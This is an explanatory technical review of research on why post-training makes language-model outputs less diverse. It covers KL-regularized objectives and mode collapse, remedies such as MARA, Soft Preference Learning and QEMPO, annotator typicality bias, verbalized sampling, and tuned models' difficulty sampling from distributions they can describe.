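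A weak base model gives few helpful answers, so this test alone could have missed a lot. The team repeated it after adding instructions and three worked examples to the base model's prompt, which raised helpfulness to 4.3 on the open questions without retraining. These better answers overlapped even more with the chat model's.

GPT-4 also sorted the answers to the contested questions by stance. Most base-model answers took one side, while most chat answers presented both, and the chat model was much more consistent across its five samples. This is good evidence that variety between answers was replaced by variety within them. But presenting both sides is not always an improvement. One question was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and the label "both" covers false balance as well as fair accounts of real disputes.

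The team also tried to make the base model imitate the chat model through prompting alone, using examples of chat answers and a summary of the desired answer. On the open questions, the best of five attempts had a word-stem overlap of 0.33 with a real chat answer, close to the average overlap of 0.34 between two chat answers. This supports the view that tuning selects from what the base model could already write. However, the comparison favors the base model, because it sets the best of five attempts against an average and the summary supplied much of the content.

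Lake and colleagues tested only open models of up to 7 billion parameters, and only in English. They warn against taking their results as evidence that tuned models will handle diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings.

### Where sameness is right

Whether a loss of variety matters also depends on the request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types and defines what counts as a real difference in each.

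| Type of request | Example | What should differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Many correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The country |
| Random choice | Roll a die | The number |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors 196 has | The method |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution |
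| Encyclopedic question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, genre and so on |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The point of view |

For the first type, less variety is an improvement, since a model that gives two different answers must be wrong at least once. Less variety is harmful for prompts that ask for a riddle or a gift idea. A diversity score averaged over all eight types combines both effects.

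Twenty-two people labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or meaningfully different, as a check of these definitions against ordinary judgement. Half saw the definitions, and the majority verdicts of the two groups had a correlation of 0.90. Language models that judged with the definitions had correlations of 0.90–0.94 with the people who had not seen them, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.60 for the classifier behind Distinct-k. The study was small, with 15 pairs for each of seven types, and it left out mathematical problems because the annotators lacked the background.

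The team also tested questions with only one correct answer. Models gave about two different answers in five responses when the team raised the temperature or asked for something different. When the prompt explained that only one answer was correct, the three commercial models in the test kept to one. That answer was not necessarily correct, since most of these questions came from SimpleQA, on which GPT-4o was right less than 40% of the time. When a model repeats the same wrong answer, users also lose a useful sign that it is guessing.

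Jain and colleagues suggest that crude measurement partly explains the apparent trade-off between diversity and quality. For GPT-4o, methods that increased vocabulary diversity substantially lowered a reward model's scores. The loss almost disappeared when the team used measures of diversity and quality designed for each type of task, although it was more noticeable for two small open models. Most of their experiments changed only how they sampled from finished models, so the results cannot show what tuning had removed. In some preliminary training experiments, they found that preference tuning does not necessarily collapse differences a user would notice.

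### Whether the good answers kept their variety

If tuning removed only errors, the remaining good answers should differ from one another as much as before. Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on checkable instructions and mathematics and found that on several tasks they differ less. By Vendi score, the base model's correct answers contained about 1.7 effective modes, compared with 1.3–1.6 for the finished models on most checkable tasks. That gap is small, but the duplicates Shypula and colleagues found among valid programs also suggest that tuning reduces variety among good answers. In a direct reply to Lake and colleagues, Karouzos and colleagues conclude that quality control and harmful narrowing both occur, in proportions that depend on the task.

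For stories and advice, it is unknown how much of the lost variety was error, because no program can check whether an answer is good. Shypula and colleagues compared valid answers only for programs, and their story score combines quality with variety. The view that most of the loss was error is therefore best supported for code, and much less certain for the requests where users would most like a choice.

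The claim that narrowing harms nobody is weakest where people's values differ. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) argues that a uniform set of answers must then favour one part of the range of views. Presenting both sides avoids some of this, but it still requires choosing which sides to include and how much space to give each. If a model gives the same survey every time, everyone gets the same selection and emphasis.

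One long answer also does not provide the separate samples that some methods need. A majority vote works only if each sample contains a definite answer, and a search needs distinct candidates to test, preferably ones that fail for different reasons. On HumanEval, Olmo 3's Think model solved more problems than Instruct on a single attempt (88% against 81%), but Instruct solved slightly more within 16 attempts (98% against 96%). The gap at 16 attempts is only about four problems, so it is suggestive at best.

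A user can ask for a list and treat each item as a candidate. Tuned models avoid repeating themselves within a list, as West and Potts found with random numbers. But each item depends on the earlier ones, so a mistaken assumption near the start can affect all of them. Stories are even harder to combine in one answer, so when a model's stories become more alike, its users mostly get fewer different stories.

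## The view that the training objective causes the narrowing

Broken answers cannot explain all of the narrowing, since Olmo 3's correct answers also became more alike. Another explanation is that developers are unintentionally training towards a narrow distribution. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find that in many common settings, the distribution over answers that scores highest on the standard objective puts nearly all its probability on one kind of answer. If so, more thorough training would narrow the answers further.

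### The distribution that training aims for

The standard objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty. For a single prompt, leaving $x$ out of the notation, it is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

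The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi)=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The objective is therefore highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. This formula is older than the argument about collapse, and DPO is derived from it.

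Nobody can compute $Z$, which is a sum over every possible text, but it cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right measures how much more likely one answer is than the other under the reference model. The second is the difference in reward, multiplied by $1/\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues base most of their argument on this equation.

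### Small gaps in reward

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the higher-reward answer only 52.5% of the time. The table shows how often the optimal policy would give each answer.

| $\beta$ | How many times likelier the higher-scoring answer is | Its share, if there are only two answers |
|---|---|---|
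| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | effectively 100% |

The model reproduces the split among the people who judged the answers only at $\beta=1$. Developers usually choose much smaller values. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for preference tuning, and GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common.

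Slocum and colleagues express the same result in terms of votes. If a share $p$ of people prefer an answer, its optimal probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$ this raises the vote share to the tenth power, so an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%. They also imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. The formula makes that about 98% and 2%, so the model would rarely try coordinates even if no other method worked.

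Reward models make this worse in practice. *Artificial Hivemind* found that they tend to score some answers above others that people consider equally good. With a small $\beta$, such an arbitrary difference is enough to remove the lower-scoring answer almost entirely.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. In practice, though, a model will never produce an answer that is 10⁴³ times less likely than another.

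### Equal rewards, and a case where two answers swap places

When two answers have the same reward, the second term of the equation is zero, so $\beta$ doesn't affect the ratio of their probabilities. That ratio is the same under the optimal policy as under the reference model. This is usually the case with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1. If the reference model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy will too, however weak the penalty.

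GX-Chen and colleagues present this as a failing, because training never promotes a rare correct answer over a common one. But it also means that, when correct answers have exactly equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps all the variety the reference model had among them. In the entropy formula given earlier, $q$ rises and $H(\pi\mid G)$ stays the same.

Usually both the rewards and the head starts differ. GX-Chen and colleagues simulate a case with a familiar answer and a better one. The familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7% (a log-probability of −4.05). The better answer has a reward of 1.0 but a reference probability of only 0.26% (−5.95). The two are equally likely when the magnified reward gap cancels the head start:

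$$\beta=\frac{1.0-0.75}{-4.05-(-5.95)}=\frac{0.25}{1.90}\approx 0.132$$

| $\beta$ | Probability of the better answer relative to the familiar one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.132 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | about 11 billion |

In the simulation, the preference did flip between 0.15 and 0.10. The two answers' probabilities stay within a factor of two of each other only while $\beta$ is between about 0.10 and 0.21, and with three or more good answers, usually no value of $\beta$ makes them all equally likely. So $\beta$ is a poor control for variety, because a low setting favours the highest-scoring answers and a high one favours those the reference model already gave most often.

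### How far real training follows the formula

The formula describes the optimum of the training objective, which real training may not reach. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the standard objective, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured, but not all did. A run that settles on 2 has moved away from the optimum, which would keep the starting model's preference for 1. The outcome must therefore depend on the path training takes as well as on the optimum.

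Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an account of that path. They treat each final answer $i$ as a single option with probability $p_i$ and show that, under idealised training,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage, the answer's reward minus the current average. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the one that the model gives more often gets the larger push, so its lead grows. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal.

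That conclusion is too strong. As wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches that of a correct answer, the advantage shrinks towards zero and the drift slows. Take two correct answers at 30% and 20% and one wrong answer at 50%. By the time the wrong answer is down to 1%, their equation has turned the 60–40 split between the correct answers into about 83–17. That is a real loss of variety, and it does not appear in the formula for the optimum, but it is well short of total collapse. A KL penalty would pull the split back towards 60–40, though only weakly if $\beta$ is small. (The remedy they propose, dividing each reward by how often its answer appears among the samples, is one of several changed objectives for reasoning models.)

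Other measurements fit the formula unevenly. Kirk and colleagues found that a heavier KL penalty reduced variety instead of preserving it. Olmo 3's Think model lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward or KL penalty. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty either, and with $\beta=0$ the objective doesn't favour any particular way of dividing probability among correct answers. The formula best fits the loss of variety at the DPO stage of the Instruct lineage. The objective is a plausible cause of losses during preference tuning, but it can't be the main cause of all the variety lost in post-training.

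### Would the other KL divergence help?

The KL divergence is not symmetric. The standard penalty is the *reverse* KL, which averages over the tuned model's answers. The *forward* KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's answers and grows very large if the tuned model almost stops giving an answer that the reference model gave often. Textbooks call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mass-covering, so replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL looks like an obvious fix.

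Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to divergences other than the reverse KL. Standard DPO scores an answer by $\beta$ times the logarithm of $u$, the ratio of the answer's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model. They showed that other functions of $u$ can replace the logarithm, each corresponding to a different divergence. For the forward KL, the function is $-1/u$. In their experiments, the choice of divergence shifted the balance between reward and diversity. They regard the reverse KL as good for alignment performance and bad for diversity.

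GX-Chen and colleagues object that the textbook labels come from a different situation, in which the model being fitted is too simple to match its target. A single bell curve fitted to two peaks has to either choose one peak or stretch across both. A large language model can represent both peaks, and then either divergence is at its lowest when the match is exact. What the swap does change is the optimal policy, which becomes

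$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. (The formula assumes that the reference model can already give at least one of the highest-scoring answers.) Two answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they keep the reference model's ratio here too. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this penalty is not the same as minimising a forward KL towards any fixed target, so the usual intuition about covering the target does not carry over.

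The two penalties still differ under their formula. Suppose there are only two answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9.

| $\beta$ | Ratio with reverse KL | Ratio with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 200 |

The forward penalty leaves far more probability on the slightly lower-scoring answer than the reverse penalty does, but it also leaves far more on bad answers. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the bad answer keeps a probability of 4.8% with the forward penalty and 0.005% with the reverse one. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in methods that fit a model directly to an explicit target distribution. In these methods, the forward KL covers more of the target but leaves noticeable probability on low-reward answers, and a family of divergences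 between the forward and reverse KL allows a compromise.

The best reply from supporters of forward KL is that it can make a model rehearse what it already knew, an argument that has little to do with the shape of the optimum. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *The Choice of Divergence*. Before training, they sample answers from the initial model and identify the prompts it handles almost perfectly. They apply the forward KL only to those prompts, using correct answers, and drop the penalty on harder prompts so that the model can explore. They report better accuracy than a standard algorithm on both single and repeated attempts at mathematics and database queries. Models trained with a reverse KL penalty or no penalty could still answer only about 85% of the problems they had previously solved. Because the model rehearses correct answers, the method largely avoids the drawback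 of preserving bad ones.

Another possibility is to minimise the forward KL towards the reward-based target itself. That requires samples from the target, which nobody has, so *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates it within each group of answers the model has just produced. Such a method can only cover answers the model already samples. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar limit, since it amounts to minimising a forward KL towards its training examples. If those examples are narrow, as Think's may have been, the model will be too.

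### Giving all good answers the same target

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and change the rewards, so that any two good answers end up equally likely. They call the method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). For each batch of sampled answers, it works as follows:

1. Score the answers and set a threshold $\tau$ for what counts as good.
2. Among the good answers, choose as the anchor $z$ the one with the highest reference probability.
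3. Replace the reward of each good answer $y$ with $r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$.
4. Leave the other rewards alone and carry out an ordinary training step.

Putting the new reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ and gives every good answer the same value, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$. In the earlier example, with $\beta=0.1$ and a threshold of 0.7, the familiar answer is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.75. The better answer's reward falls from 1.0 to $0.75+0.1\times1.90=0.94$, which is just enough to offset the familiar answer's higher probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. MARA therefore does not favor better answers over worse ones once they are above the threshold.

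On the task of choosing 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned a nearly even split and still followed the format. In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, the team trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with a reward model, counting scores in an upper percentile of each batch as good. They then drew ten answers to each prompt in a set from NoveltyBench and scored the answers' quality with a different reward model. GRPO and RLOO in the table are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

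| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Mean embedding distance | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The quality scores are encouraging, but the evidence on variety is weak. GRPO and RLOO hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, so MARA had little to restore. The standard errors on that number are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version's gain looks larger than noise. Embedding distance did not recover at all.

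The chemistry results are similar. Chemical language models write molecules as strings of characters, and here they were used to search for molecules that were predicted to bind to a particular protein and could be made in a laboratory. Within 10,000 reward evaluations, adding MARA to REINVENT, a leading algorithm for this work, produced 4–12% more unique high-scoring molecules in the main comparisons. With other REINVENT settings, adding MARA produced fewer in three of eight comparisons. The molecules were also not consistently more varied in structure. On one task, the number of structurally distant molecules fell from 67 to 59, although the ranges across repeated runs overlapped.

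MARA depends heavily on the threshold. The choice is obvious when a checker grades mathematics answers, but if the threshold is a percentile of reward-model scores, some answers in every batch will pass even if all of them are poor.

The larger danger is an answer that scores well because of a flaw in the reward model. Suppose a string of rare tokens has a reference log-probability 100 below the anchor's, and $\beta$ is 0.01. The KL penalty would normally lower the string's score by about one point relative to the anchor. If the string's reward passes the threshold, MARA adds that point back. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the method as selectively reducing the penalty for high-reward answers, but a flawed reward model will sometimes give high rewards to answers that don't deserve them.

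MARA also evens out probability across texts rather than across ideas. If the ten rainy-Sunday answers from earlier were the only good ones, its target would give the museum 60% and the bread 40%, because the museum has six wordings and the bread has four.

### Rewarding entropy separately

Slocum and colleagues start from the observation that the KL penalty does two jobs at once:

$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

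$H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the tuned model's answers. The cross-entropy, $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, is large when the tuned model gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own coefficient, $\alpha$. The optimal policy becomes proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}e^{r(y)/\alpha}$, and setting $\alpha=\beta$ recovers the standard method. With $\beta=0.1$ and two answers that the reference model gives equally often, the 80–20 preference makes the tuned model give the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time at $\alpha=0.1$, 99.9% at $\alpha=0.2$ and 80% at $\alpha=1$.

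Raising $\alpha$ acts like a sampling temperature applied to whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each token separately, and over a long answer the unlikely tokens add up until the text becomes incoherent. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of complete answers but keeps their ranking, so the most preferred answer stays the most likely.

The team used Soft Preference Learning to train Mistral-7B-Instruct on human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, then compared the method with DPO at a range of temperatures. It gave a better trade-off than adjusting DPO's temperature alone on all nine combinations of three quality and three diversity measures, and on six it also beat DPO with more careful sampling methods, including min-p. In a mathematics experiment, ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems,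 with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than ordinary DPO and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature.

Quality still fell when $\alpha$ was high, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the preference data may be one reason. Raters disagreed about 37% of the time in the dataset the study used, and researchers think much of that disagreement was random error. The exponent that exaggerates the majority view cancels individual mistakes, as a vote would, but it also erases minority tastes. The preference data don't distinguish between the two, so a model that matched the data faithfully would reproduce both.

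In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) want the model to give each answer as often as people would choose it according to the reward model, so that $\pi(y)=e^{r(y)}/\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}$. They prove that the only term that can be added to the reward to achieve this is entropy with a weight of exactly 1, apart from extra terms that don't affect the optimum. In the notation of Soft Preference Learning, that is $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$.

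The standard objective misses this target even with a perfect reward model, because the tuned model's probabilities still depend on the reference model's. If people are evenly split between two answers and the reference model prefers one by 99 to 1, a model tuned at $\beta=1$ will still prefer it by 99 to 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority preference practically disappears, *preference collapse*. They found many pairs of Llama-2-7B answers with such lopsided probabilities, possibly because longer texts have much lower probabilities. Replacing the KL penalty with the alternatives that Wang and colleagues studied does not help, because their formulas also include the reference probabilities.

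Dropping the reference model failed badly on a small model, OPT-1.3B. The trained model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it was choosing among at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF, and its text did not read naturally. The likely reason is the number of possible texts. OPT has about 50,000 tokens, which allow some 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, almost all of them meaningless. Even if the reward model scored each meaningless string 50 points below a good answer, together they would be about 10²⁵ times as probable as that answer. An entropy bonus this strong works only if the reward model is reliable on text unlike its training data.

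Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference model back as a filter, applying the entropy term only to answers whose reference probability is above a cutoff and the KL penalty to the rest. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. However, Llama-2-7B's output became less varied by the team's own entropy measure, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and its average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. If the reward model is wrong, a tuned model that matches it also reproduces its errors in proportion.

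### Entropy with a floor on quality

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, begin with an ideal policy that places nearly all its probability, $1-\epsilon$, on acceptable answers and spreads it evenly among them. For this policy, $q$ is close to 1 and $H(\pi\mid G)$ is as large as possible. Nobody can list the acceptable answers for most requests, so the paper instead maximises entropy while keeping the average reward at least as high as that of standard RLHF.

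An average reward is a weaker guarantee, because an average of 0.9 could mean that every answer scores 0.9, or that nine tenths of the answers score 1 and the rest score 0.

The solution, QEMPO, is proportional to $e^{\lambda r(y)}$. The standard RLHF policy also satisfies the constraint, so QEMPO must have at least as much entropy as that policy if $\lambda$ is set to meet the constraint exactly. In the experiments, the team chose $\lambda$ by hand. A second version, QEMPO-KL, also limits the distance from the reference model.

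Pan and colleagues present their approach as distinct from Soft Preference Learning, but in DPO-style training the QEMPO-KL loss is the Soft Preference Learning loss with the coefficients renamed. Its main settings correspond to $\alpha=0.014$ and $\beta=0.01$. QEMPO is the same loss with $\beta=0$ and $\alpha=0.004$. Their comparison of the three methods is therefore mostly a comparison of coefficient settings. Each cell in the table gives the average of lexical, semantic and syntactic diversity, followed by GPT-4o's quality score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

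| Model | Before training | Standard objective | Soft Preference Learning | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 44.1 / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 | 42.5 / 6.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 38.3 / 7.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

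QEMPO beat the standard objective on both quality and diversity for all four models, although some of the quality gains were tiny. Soft Preference Learning did well on Qwen2.5-7B and badly on Llama-3.1-8B. All four models had already been tuned as assistants, so the experiment tests a further round of tuning and provides little evidence about recovering diversity that earlier rounds removed.

QEMPO's gains also can't come from reaching the theoretical optimum, where it would exaggerate small reward gaps even more than the method it is meant to improve. With the team's setting of $\lambda=250$, a reward gap of 0.1 would make one answer about 70 billion times as likely as another, compared with 22,000 times for the standard objective at $\beta=0.01$. The results probably depend on short training that stops well before the optimum.

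In an experiment with reinforcement learning on mathematics, Pan and colleagues first applied the entropy term to every answer without a quality check, and the reward dropped sharply. When the model's answers earned no reward, it could still lower its training loss by becoming more random, which made the answers worse. Training became stable once the researchers applied the term only to correct answers. For a story or a piece of advice, the reward model would have to determine which answers qualify, and each time it wrongly approved one, the entropy term would encourage randomness where the answers were already bad.

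## The view that training data cause the narrowing

The standard objective amplifies small gaps in reward but doesn't create them. According to the data view, the narrowing starts with what annotators prefer and the example answers that developers collect, so even a perfect reward model and optimiser would produce a narrow assistant.

### A taste for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators favour text that feels familiar, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. They call this typicality bias and base the claim on older findings in psychology, such as that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily read statements as truer.

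To model the bias, they use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and add a multiple of it to the reward. With the prompt left out of the notation, the biased reward is

$$r(y)=u(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $u$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ is simply $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, so

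$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{u(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, the last factor is constant, so only the reference distribution raised to the power $\gamma$ remains, with $\gamma$ above 1. Suppose a reference model answers the rainy-Sunday question in one word, "museum" 60% of the time and "baking" 40%. Without the bias, a tuned model would keep that split. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7, and the tuned model answers "museum" 94% of the time and "baking" 6%.

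That value of $\alpha$ comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17–19 percentage points when it went from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical. In four other preference datasets, base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability about 54–62% of the time.

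However, equally correct answers can differ in usefulness. A clear, complete answer may also be more probable, in which case the annotators were partly rewarding quality. The other four datasets do not even control for correctness, and in one of them GPT-4 made the choices.

The team estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the exponent $\gamma$ should therefore be $1+\alpha/(\beta n)$. At 200 tokens, the measured bias gives a $\gamma$ of about 1.03 when $\beta=0.1$ and 1.3 when $\beta=0.01$. The bias looks real, but for answers longer than a few words it sharpens the distribution far less than a $\gamma$ of 6.7 would.

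Developers now get much of their preference data from models instead of people. If tuning made models favour predictable text more when judging, each generation of judges could pass on a stronger bias than the last. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly it favours predictable writing as a judge. That makes escalating bias less likely, although a judge may favour predictable text from the start.

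### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The prompt asks for five responses, each with a numeric probability, drawn at random from the full distribution or from its unlikely tails. They reason that every prompt has its own most typical reply. When the prompt is "tell me a joke about coffee", that reply is the most typical coffee joke, but when it asks for five jokes with probabilities, the reply is a spread of jokes, which might resemble the spread the base model learned. They prove only that a stated distribution can match the base model's if the model states it accurately.

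On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6–2.1 times the semantic diversity of asking for one answer at a time, with 30 answers per prompt in both cases. Human annotators also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
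| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list, both for jokes and for 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state. On the questions, a hundred answers covered 10% of the correct ones when requested one at a time, 64% in plain lists and 67% in lists with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. Adding probabilities seems to help mainly with poems and stories.

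The team also measured diversity on the poem task at successive training stages of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The base model scored 45%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 21% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after DPO, while verbalized sampling kept it near 30% throughout.

Quality held up fairly well, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The basic version of the prompt lowered it somewhat, mostly in smaller models, and requesting more answers per reply increased variety but lowered quality slightly further. On 300 factual questions, the answer with the highest stated probability was correct 33% of the time, compared with 31% for ordinary prompting. The team also tested safety by sending 353 harmful requests to six models. The refusal rate fell from 98.2% to 97.5%, within the reported margin of variation, and was 97.2% when the prompt requested a plain list.

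### Describing a spread without sampling from it

Tuned models that can list varied answers with sensible probabilities generally can't draw single answers in those proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, then asked for one answer in each of 200 separate calls. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so it was evidently responding to the instruction. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. With 42 forbidden, it gave 37 in 52%.

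Jang and colleagues measure the error as the share of probability that would have to move for the answers to match the target. With eight prompts for one draw at a time, some with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, the average error was 0.43–0.52. With two prompts for the whole distribution in one reply, it was 0.03. Raising the temperature would not fix the single draws, because on some targets the top two options' log-probabilities differed by more than 14. A 70–30 split would then need a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting was 2.

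The prompt behind the 0.03 result stated the target, so the model only had to repeat it. A test on 100 opinion-survey questions is more informative because the prompt did not contain the answer. GPT-4o first answered each question as 100 people with different demographic profiles, and the pooled answers had an error of 0.46 against the real survey. When it estimated the public's answers directly in a single reply, the error was 0.22. For simulations that need a separate answer from each persona, shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36.

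The sampling failure grows with post-training. In three model families with 7–8 billion parameters, the base models had an average error of about 0.20 and the instruct models 0.34–0.54. In the OLMo 2 family, the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. A Qwen2.5 model trained on trillions of further non-instruction tokens did no worse than its base model, so more training does not by itself cause the problem. Mistral's instruct model, which its developers describe as using only supervised fine-tuning, also had a much larger error than its base model, so the problem can occur without preference training.

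Together, the two studies suggest that fine-tuned models retain much of the information about alternative answers, but that single replies no longer reflect this variety. When the options are short, a user can recover it by asking the model to list them all with probabilities, then using a random number generator to choose one according to those probabilities.

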